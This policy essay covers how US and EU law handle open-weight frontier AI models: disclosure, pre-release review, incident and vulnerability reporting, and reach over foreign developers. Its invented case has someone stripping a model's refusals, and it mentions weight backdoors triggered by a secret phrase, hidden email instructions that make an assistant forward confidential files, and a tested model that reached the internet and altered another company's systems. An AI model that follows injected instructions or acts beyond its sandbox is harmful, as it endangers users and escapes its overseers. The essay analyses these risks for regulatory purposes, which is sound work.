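California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they decide whether to release a model. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days.

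A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A large developer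 that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes most of its content from SB 53 and applies from 1 January 2027. The amendments dropped an earlier ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file an ownership statement with a new state office. Illinois has enacted a law on the same subjects, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from CSIS, another think tank, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

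These laws mostly require a developer to keep its own promises. Suppose A, the developer in the invented case, is a large developer whose framework says it will test models as released. A has complied with SB 53 even if it never checked what its model could do after someone like B removed its refusals. It would be in more trouble if it had promised to test altered versions but didn't.

The revenue test also lets some open-weight developers disclose less, because a company that gives its weights away earns less from them. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, train a model above the compute threshold and publish the weights, yet California would require it to disclose only the page of basic facts.

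### What the EU's open-source exemption lifts

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of any general-purpose model, usually its developer, four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and hand it to the authorities if they ask;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

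The open-source exemption removes the first two requirements. Developers outside the EU who qualify for it also don't have to appoint a representative there. All developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence fails if it forbids commercial use or makes very large users obtain separate permission. Llama's licence fails for the second reason, and the Kimi K3 licence, which requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement, probably does too.

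The drafters reasoned that an open release already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. But the release reveals little about the training data, so the exemption does not cover the duties about data.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their developers owe all four basic duties and must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. This follows from the reasoning behind the exemption, because published weights let outsiders study a model but don't include a measurement of how dangerous it is, and by the time outsiders have made one, the developer can no longer act on it. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will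 meet the threshold. According to the Act's recitals, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

The exemption is narrower than people often suppose. It lets developers of less powerful models skip some documentation, but doesn't reduce the requirements for developers of the most powerful ones.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of systemic-risk models can comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where these would help reduce the risks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't remove copies that people have saved. Developers of models that were on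 the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The bill with the most detailed public history is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and its cosponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier.

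Its duties increase with the size of the developer, and each tier also owes the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model |
| Large frontier | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
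| Very large frontier | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The annual auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The licensed organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. It must report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The penalty for violating most of these duties would be up to $1 million a day.

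The bill treats precautions as good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the Hand formula, but it compares totals, while the Hand formula compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and $5 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and a $3 million precaution would cut the harm to $1 billion. A developer that skipped the precaution would be careless under the Hand formula but would pass the bill's test. Widely used open-weight models have large benefits, so they could pass even if their developers skipped worthwhile precautions.

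The July text has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment much as California does, and gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new risk assessment. If A had offered its model through a website for six months and then published the weights, it would need a second transparency report. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, expressly includes releasing an open-source system in its definition of deployment.

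The text is less clear about how a developer should count dangers that already exist elsewhere. It excludes information that is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse its model's answers by showing that DeepSeek's model gives the same ones. But help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and help from a rival open-weight model arguably is. The two phrases imply conflicting baselines, and a final text should use only one.

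### Stopping a release in time

Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could come first, lasting up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring ten years in prison.

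Before release, this suits open weights well. A 45-day wait does the developer and its users some harm, but they can recover from it, whereas publishing the wrong weights is irreversible. After release, the order achieves much less. It would cover fine-tuned versions of the model, including B's, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted in concert with them. B acted alone, so the order would not bind B. C might have to take down A's official files, but C is probably not acting in concert with A when it hosts B's.

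The rules are weak on notice because a developer may publish its transparency report at the same time as the weights, leaving the Secretary no time to read it before release. A licensed verifier would monitor the largest companies and have to refer any imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which might give some warning. Neither requirement would apply to smaller developers. They would not even need a safety framework, and because the transparency report covers only assessments made under one, they might have no risk results to report. Requiring the authority to receive the report several weeks before any weights are published would fix the notice problem with little added burden. The EU's notification rule already partly serves this purpose.

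Most of the bill's requirements would also take effect slowly. If it became law on 1 January 2027, officials would have until the end of June to write the main rules. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this rulemaking power "narrow". Safety frameworks and the first outside audits would be due in January 2028. Very large developers would need a licensed verifier one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take work, which probably means mid-2028 or later. The transparency-report requirement has no start date of its own, so it would apply from enactment.

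The July text would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws survive, but the bar covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, so much of SB 53 and RAISE would be at risk. The earlier draft had much broader preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

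*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, shows how far that draft departed from the state laws. The draft exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, which would have excused some open-weight start-ups from even the basic report. The July bill removed that exemption.

### Trahan's revision, MONITOR and SAFE

By early December there were three main bills, all from this autumn. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One is Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The revision no longer displaces stronger state laws. It keeps the independent verification organisations and is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

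Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already favoured placing independent monitors inside AI companies. The bill goes further and would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards.

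| Bill | Who checks the model | How officials could stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | The developer and outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Largely displaced |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verifiers | Power to block dangerous models | Kept |
| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | Refusing approval | Kept |
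| SAFE draft | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary's power to block release, plus emergency orders | Kept |

All three would rely, to differing degrees, on public documents and inspection. SAFE's outline, which Rep. Sara Jacobs's office released in November, proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from developers, with civil penalties for violations.

MONITOR has the best timing for open weights because a developer would need approval before an irreversible release. This advantage depends on what the approval covers. A licence to run a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for abuse, should not also permit publishing the weights. The July FRONTIER text sensibly treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment.

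SAFE's government evaluators would depend less on the companies they test than verifiers hired by those companies would. But most of the draft would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the emergency halting powers would take effect almost at once. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, routine testing would start in July 2028. Open-weight models recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so developers will probably publish weights that match today's strongest closed models well before then. Until testing starts, the Secretary would have to decide on emergency orders using whatever evidence the companies or outside researchers had produced.

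### The executive branch's own review

The federal government already reviews some new models without a statute. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Participation is officially voluntary, but MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only because a company that refuses could face export controls or some other intervention. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from an advocacy group, states that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

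Third Way's *Check Before Launch* gives an example of the harm secrecy causes. The administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and later lifted the restrictions, without explaining the decision or saying what had changed to make the model safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but got very different treatment. Customers therefore could not tell whether clearance reflected the evidence or the company's relations with the White House.

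The July FRONTIER text would have restrained this practice by making the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's work on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR would instead turn something like the current practice into law.

Open-weight models apparently escape the review. MacCarthy, writing in August, attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms to prevent restrictions on Chinese models. The exclusion can have perverse results. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exclusion, publishing the weights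 would exempt the successor from review, even though Meta would have less control over it.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced in October, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An audit takes longer than hiring an auditor, so a developer could meet the deadline and publish weights in January before the auditor had examined them. The auditor's contract should cover planned releases as well as the company's general procedures.

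### Is there any point in testing a model that people can alter?

Opponents of reviewing open-weight models argue that a model may refuse every dangerous request in testing, but criminals will use a copy altered to comply. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. On this view, the official test result is worse than useless because it reassures people about a model that attackers won't use.

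MacCarthy replies that safeguards are still worth building even if they can be removed. That supports keeping them, but it does not justify a test that measures only the safeguards.

This is a strong objection to tests that only count refusals, but testers can remove the model's safeguards themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testing the model in that state gives a far more informative estimate of the capabilities an attacker would have.

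Testing this way changes what a reviewer has to decide. The reviewer of a hosted model can ask whether filters, monitoring and refusals together reduce the risk enough. Most of those protections are gone once the weights are open, so the reviewer must judge whether the model's remaining abilities are acceptable in anyone's hands. The test is useful unless the developer has already decided to publish regardless of the results.

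American law does not explicitly require developers to test altered versions of their models. SB 53 does not, and neither does the July text of the FRONTIER bill, although it comes close by accident. The bill would require developers to assess the risk from deploying a model, and deploying includes letting others modify it, so a developer that tested only the unmodified model would arguably have missed part of that risk. The EU's code of practice is clearer. It calls for signatories to bring out a model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, and mentions fine-tuning as one method. Congress or the new Under Secretary could write an equivalent rule in one sentence.

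### What to publish and what to tell only an authority

A thorough test of an altered model produces information that attackers want. A report on the test may record which training examples removed the model's refusals without damaging its other skills, which tools helped it complete an intrusion, and which steps in making a pathogen it still gets wrong. A company can often block an attack described in its report if the model is closed, but if the weights are open, a reader could download the model and follow the methods in the report.

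Existing laws let developers withhold some of this information. California allows them to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe the redactions and keep the original for five years. The state does not automatically receive the original, but it does receive, in confidence, a regular summary of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models. In the EU, technical documentation and detailed model reports go to the authorities, and the public receives less information.

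The July FRONTIER text would give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of whatever a developer redacted. That is better than California's rule, because someone outside the company can check whether the missing passage was really dangerous. The drafting is untidy, though, because a separate clause on annual audits would give the Under Secretary the redacted report. The bill is stricter about licensed verifiers' reports. Companies may remove only what is reasonably necessary, and federal or participating state officials can have a redaction reviewed. Developers' own transparency reports have no such procedure, even though they would be the main public source on a newly released model.

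Secrecy also protects less with open weights than with closed ones. If a skilled outsider can discover in an afternoon that fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, leaving that fact out of a report will delay attackers only briefly, but it will make it harder for a hospital to decide whether to strengthen its defences, or for a host to decide whether to carry the model.

A reasonable rule would make developers publish whether they tested an altered version of the model, who did the testing, roughly how much effort it took, and how the result compared with models already available, both open and closed. Developers would give the training examples, prompts and successful attack paths to the authority instead. OpenAI's publications on gpt-oss show that a developer can tell the public a good deal about such a test, including its limitations.

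A court might still be able to obtain a document that a developer has sent to the authority. The July text exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, so a journalist could not get them from the Commerce Department. But the exemption does not cover lawsuits, and the company must keep unredacted copies for at least five years. If A were large enough to need a verifier, the hospitals could ask a judge to order A to hand over the reports, and A would probably have to argue for limits on who may read them.

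## How are flaws and incidents reported once the weights are public?

The well-established process for handling software security flaws assumes that somebody can fix the flaw and that users will want the fix. With open weights, often neither is true. Reporting laws place the duty mainly on the developer, who may know nothing about copies it doesn't run. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now gives companies as little as 24 hours to report attacks that exploit their digital products. It probably doesn't cover a bare file of weights, and even if it did, A would not have to report D's attack on the hospitals.

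### How disclosure works when there is a fix

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the software's maintainers receive a private report of a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and agree on a release date with everyone who has to distribute the fix. Until then, they all keep the flaw secret under an embargo. The maintainers publish the fix and the warning together, because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. In July 2026, attackers took ninety minutes to do this with a flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*.

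The emergency patches of October 2026 for PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, show how much can go wrong even when a fix exists. Two flaws let an outsider run code on a server without a password. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team drafted several fixes, but each threatened to break existing software, make servers easier to crash, or require changes to many outside extensions. The team decided by consensus and knew of no working attack, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

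On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack on PHP, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. On 24 August, another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to exploit it. The fix became the PHP Foundation's top security priority, but most people don't get PHP directly from the project. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), a member of the team explained that a fix has to pass through the companies and volunteers who package PHP for different systems. These packagers received the patch early. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts, and firewall companies prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to update.

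The embargo failed on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. A forum user later admitted breaking the embargo by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The project moved the release forward by a day. Moussouris (2026) adds in *PHP2Shell* that Calif then posted a video of the attack by mistake. The next morning Chainguard, a software security company that had received the patch in confidence, published corrected versions more than six hours before the coordinated release.

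Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended publishing early by saying that attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation replied that its team had found no working public exploit. Both may have been right, since InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. Publishing early protected Chainguard's customers, but it also gave attackers a patch to study while most other servers had no patch available. Nobody had settled in advance who could end the embargo or what evidence would justify ending it.

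Such secrets are also getting harder to keep. Lorenc said that after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, his team used a leading AI model to find the same flaws that night. Moussouris argues that every additional party to an embargo raises the odds of a leak. If each party independently had a 1% chance of leaking, an embargo would leak about 10% of the time with ten parties, 40% with 50, and 87% with 200. This is a good reason for any similar system for open weights to limit how many parties are told first.

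### What a report about weights can achieve

Some flaws in an open-weight release fit the ordinary routine. If the program that loads the weights has a bug that lets an attacker take over the computer, its maintainers can fix it and users will want the update. The routine also works fairly well if somebody has hidden a backdoor in the weights, such as a secret phrase that makes the model leak its user's files. The backdoor endangers the people running the model, so they have a strong reason to switch to clean weights. But retraining and testing a model usually takes longer than editing a few lines of code, and anyone who had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat that work on the new one.

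The routine fails when the model endangers people who don't run it. Suppose a researcher tells A that B's version can break into hospital networks. A can't patch B's version, and D doesn't want to install a safer one. With no fix to wait for, a long embargo only delays the warning. But full publication may be worse. The PHP team's patch showed attackers where to look, but it also gave every site owner a fix to install. A detailed account of how to strip a model's refusals gives attackers a method without giving the hospitals a fix.

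The hospitals can still use less specific information. If they know that cheap, capable attack tools are in circulation, they can install overdue security updates, disconnect old machines and check their backups without knowing how B altered the model. The PHP disclosure could also give some groups less information than others, because firewall companies could protect sites before the public learned the details. With open weights, hosts can provide some of this protection by taking files down or watching for abuse on computers they rent out.

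### The EU's 24-hour clock

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes part of this routine a legal duty for manufacturers of digital products. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report any "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in someone's system without the owner's permission. They must also report severe incidents affecting the product's security, such as those that could compromise important data or introduce malicious code into a user's network.

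| Deadline | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Early warning | Early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act |
| 72 hours after it becomes aware | General nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do | Initial assessment, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

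The manufacturer reports through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available. It can delay this on security grounds, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the national team can inform them if the manufacturer is too slow.

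The reporting deadline starts to run when a manufacturer learns of an exploited flaw. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for such flaws, but that a customer complaint or a media report triggers the deadline just as an internal discovery would. The duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, which is sensible for published weights because they might stay in use for a long time.

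Two details would work badly for weights. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, so if none ever does, the manufacturer never has to file the report. And a developer that lets anyone download a file without an account doesn't know who its users are, so it can't warn them directly. It could post a warning on the model's official page, but people who got a copy from B would have no reason to look there.

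The reports also need protection. Because manufacturers often have to report before a patch exists, the platform will collect details of many dangerous unfixed flaws in one place. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls such a registry "an extraordinary target". For ordinary software, each entry becomes less dangerous as users install the fix, but a working method for stripping the safeguards from a published model would stay useful for as long as people kept the model.

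### Does the Act cover a file of weights?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, and it counts only computer code as software. A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that computer code generally means machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial summary of the version the Commission approved in July, gives the same reading.

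Weights are more like data than code, because a separate program has to read them. One of the Act's recitals refers to openly shared "software and data", so the drafters evidently saw the two as different things. The counterargument is that weights determine what the system does much as code would, and that excluding them would leave a large gap in a law about digital security. This has some force, but the Act's definition of software is narrow, and a bare file of weights probably falls outside it. The Product Liability Directive gives claimants a better argument because its recitals list AI systems as an example of software.

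The Commission's guidance doesn't bind the courts, and the draft left open the possibility of further guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act. Until a court decides, developers should consider what they publish alongside the weights. A download that includes the program for running the model contains code, so it may well be a software product. A deployer's downloadable app almost certainly is one, which makes the weights inside it part of a covered product.

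Even when a release contains code, the Act covers it only if the developer supplies it commercially, as A probably does if it sells hosted access to the same model. A platform like C does not become a distributor just by storing other people's software in an open repository.

The Act also creates a category with lighter duties for open-source software stewards. These organisations, which include some foundations, give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturers. From 11 December 2027, a steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, effective handling of flaws and voluntary reporting, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* sets out. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, adds that stewards must report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities, but can't put the EU's CE conformity mark on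 the software they support.

A foundation that maintains a popular open-source program for running models could be a steward. One that maintains only weights probably could not, because the category depends on openly shared source code. Even so, the duties would suit such a foundation well, because none of them requires it to control what happens to a copy.

### Why the clock would not start in the invented case

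Even if a court treated A's weights as a covered product, D's attack would not fit either trigger. B exploited a weakness in A's model by removing its refusals, but did so on B's own computer, with the owner's permission. D then exploited weaknesses in the hospitals' software. The makers of that software might have to report, but A would not have to report an exploited vulnerability in its model.

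The attack was not a severe incident for A either. The model wasn't protecting the hospitals' data, and although D ran malicious code on their network, the hospitals were not users of the model. The drafters wrote the Act to protect people from flaws in the products they use, and here the danger came from a product someone else was using.

The rules fit much better when the user is the victim. Suppose a deployer sells a downloadable email assistant built on A's weights, and a criminal sends messages with hidden instructions that make the assistant forward confidential files. The deployer is the app's manufacturer, so it must send an early warning within 24 hours of having reliable evidence of the attack. The recitals also expect a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to inform whoever maintains it. If deployers treated weights as a component, A would hear about the problem from someone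 who had seen it.

### Finding out about a copy that someone else runs

AI-specific laws come closer to covering D's attack, because legislators had harm to outsiders in mind. The EU AI Act, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended in July, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also provide for incident reports from frontier developers. But a developer can report only what it learns, and A has no logs of what D did.

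A might eventually learn of the attack if police seize D's computer and find the model on it, a researcher recognises A's model in B's upload, C receives a complaint, or a journalist calls A for comment. In each case, someone other than A has the information first and often has no duty to pass it on. The hospitals know that an attack happened but may never find out that an AI model was involved.

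A shorter deadline would only make A report sooner after the journalist's call, which might come months after the attack. Extending the duty to hosts and deployers would help more. C can see that a file with its refusals removed is spreading quickly, and a company that rents out computers may notice that a customer is using them to attack hospitals. Neither should have to inspect everything its customers do, but both could reasonably be required to report serious misuse that they discover or that someone credibly reports to them.

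If developers have to report an incident only once they know about it, they also have a reason to avoid finding out. A company that publishes no address for reports will learn of fewer incidents and so have to report fewer. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this from December 2027 by requiring manufacturers to name a single point of contact, which can't consist only of automated tools. Legislators could apply the same rule to everyone who publishes powerful weights, and treat a credible message sent to that contact as knowledge even if nobody reads it.

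### Protecting the people who look for flaws

Much of the evidence about open weights will come from outside researchers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a system of AI flaw reports and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Open weights remove one obstacle to this research, because anyone can test a downloaded model without asking, while testing a closed model requires an account that the company can cancel.

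Researchers still face legal risk, because a thorough test of a published model involves removing its safeguards, as B did. If A's licence forbids this, a researcher who runs the test on a private computer and reports the result to A has breached the licence. B has breached it too, but B is anonymous and probably doesn't care, so the clause mainly deters the people whose help A needs. This is another reason for legislators not to reward developers for adding such clauses, which the AI LEAD Act might do.

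The Cyber Resilience Act will provide modest protection for people who report flaws. From December 2027, anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability, an incident or a near miss to a national response team or ENISA. These bodies must keep the information confidential, and the person reporting takes on no extra obligations. But the provision expressly leaves criminal investigations and prosecutions unaffected, and it doesn't stop a developer from suing over a licence. It also covers only products within the Act, so a report about bare weights may not qualify.

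A stronger rule would protect researchers from civil claims and prosecution if they met conditions that distinguish them from B. They would have to test the model on systems they own or have permission to use, report serious findings privately, and not distribute the altered weights. They should still be able to share the weights with an authority or another qualified tester so that someone can check the result. These conditions would not have hindered Calif's work on PHP, which took place under a programme that the PHP project had joined.

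### A workable rule for open weights

The first report should go to one public authority, whoever makes it. Developers, hosts and deployers would have to report serious incidents and credible evidence of dangerous flaws, and anyone else could do so voluntarily. The authority would then decide who can do something about the problem. When a fix exists and users will want it, the ordinary routine works and the authority should leave it alone. When no fix exists, a schedule like this would be better:

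| Time after a credible report | Who learns of it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The authority and the developer | Everything, including how to reproduce the result |
| 72 hours | The largest hosts and cloud companies | Which files are dangerous and how to recognise copies |
| 14 days | The public | What the model can do, who is at risk and how to prepare |
| 90 days | The authority | A final report, whether or not a fix exists |

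The first two deadlines match the Cyber Resilience Act's, so companies could use the procedures they already have. The others are matters of judgement. Fourteen days gives hosts time to act and security agencies time to write useful advice. Waiting much longer would achieve little, because there is no patch to wait for.

Hosts should learn of a flaw before the public does, because a public warning may prompt people to download the weights while they can. Only the largest hosts should get early notice, because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of parties told. Early notice works best for very large models, which few companies have the hardware to run. It helps less with small models, which can run on a laptop, so the public warning can come sooner.

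Known modifiers need different treatment depending on what they did. A company that fine-tuned A's model for customer service and unknowingly inherited a backdoor should get early notice, since its customers are in danger and it can protect them. The authority should not give B advance notice, because B already knows that the safeguards are gone and a warning would only give B time to upload the file elsewhere.

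The 14 days should end early if the information leaks or somebody uses the model in an attack. The authority should make that decision, to avoid repeating the PHP dispute, in which each participant judged the evidence alone. The warning and the protective advice would then be released, but the method for altering the model would stay confidential. Too many hospitals are involved to keep a secret, so they would normally learn at the same time as everyone else. If the authority had evidence that criminals were about to attack a particular hospital, it should warn that hospital immediately.

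This system would attract many bad reports. The PHP Foundation said in October that its security team had published 15 confirmed flaws since 1 July and had worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Barnes says that several screenshots of supposed PHP attacks showed a method that worked only on an altered copy of the software. An AI authority would face the same problem, but published weights make reports easier to check. The authority could require every report to identify the exact file and list the test steps, then download the same file and repeat the test.

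## Would these rules reach foreign developers, and would open release survive them?

Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights, but American and European law can reach them mainly through the domestic companies that host their models or build on them. This limit supports the main objection to liability, that American developers would stop publishing while foreign models remained just as available. The objection is strong against making developers pay for whatever strangers build from their models, but much weaker against requiring reasonable care before release.

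### The gap and who leads

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He took each open-weight model's score on an index designed to compare models over time, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the leaders were:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
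| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open | 323 | 177 |

Gaps of this size have occurred before. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The gap looks longer in hacking, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. All these figures compare public models, and the laboratories may have had stronger private ones.

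By Raschka's figures, attackers would lose about three months of progress if every Chinese open-weight model vanished, but almost none if every American one did, because K3.1 Pro is already ahead of Ergo.

Chinese models also lead in use. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family has over 113,000 derivatives on the platform Hugging Face, more than Meta's and Google's models have combined.

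### Suing a developer in China

If A, the developer in the invented case, were based in Beijing, the hospitals would first need an American court with jurisdiction over it. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against a British machine maker, which had sold through an American distributor but had not targeted that state. A free download open to the whole world may be an even weaker connection to any one state. A developer that sells hosted access to Americans is easier to bring into an American court. A federal liability statute would help, because for federal claims a court can sometimes count a foreign defendant's dealings with the whole country rather than with a single state.

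The hospitals would then have to deliver the court papers through a Chinese government office, which can take many months. Chinese law bars companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval, so A's test results might never reach the jury. If the hospitals won, they could collect only if A had assets in America or a Chinese court enforced the judgment. No treaty requires Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, although they have enforced a few. Fines would be even harder to collect, since courts rarely enforce another country's penalties.

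A dispute over Chinese drywall shows how an American court can pressure a foreign company. American homeowners sued Taishan Gypsum, whose wallboard gave off corrosive gases, and the company stopped taking part in the case. In 2014 a federal judge in Louisiana barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it rejoined the case. It did, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million. The ban worked because the companies wanted American customers. A similar ban could work on Moonshot or Alibaba, but not on a developer that only posts model files.

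MacCarthy would use the same leverage in advance by making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States. He argues that this would also give China a reason to cooperate, and that cooperation is feasible because the two countries already work together against online scam centres.

### What duties would cost hosts, deployers and importers

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of liability and disclosure rules, and the cost of a duty depends heavily on which company bears it.

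A platform that hosts models could not afford to inspect them all. If a safety review cost $500 (an invented figure), reviewing the Qwen derivatives alone would cost $56.5 million, and the platform lets people download most of them for free. If it had to inspect every model, it would probably delete nearly everything from small contributors. A duty to act on credible reports would require only a modest team.

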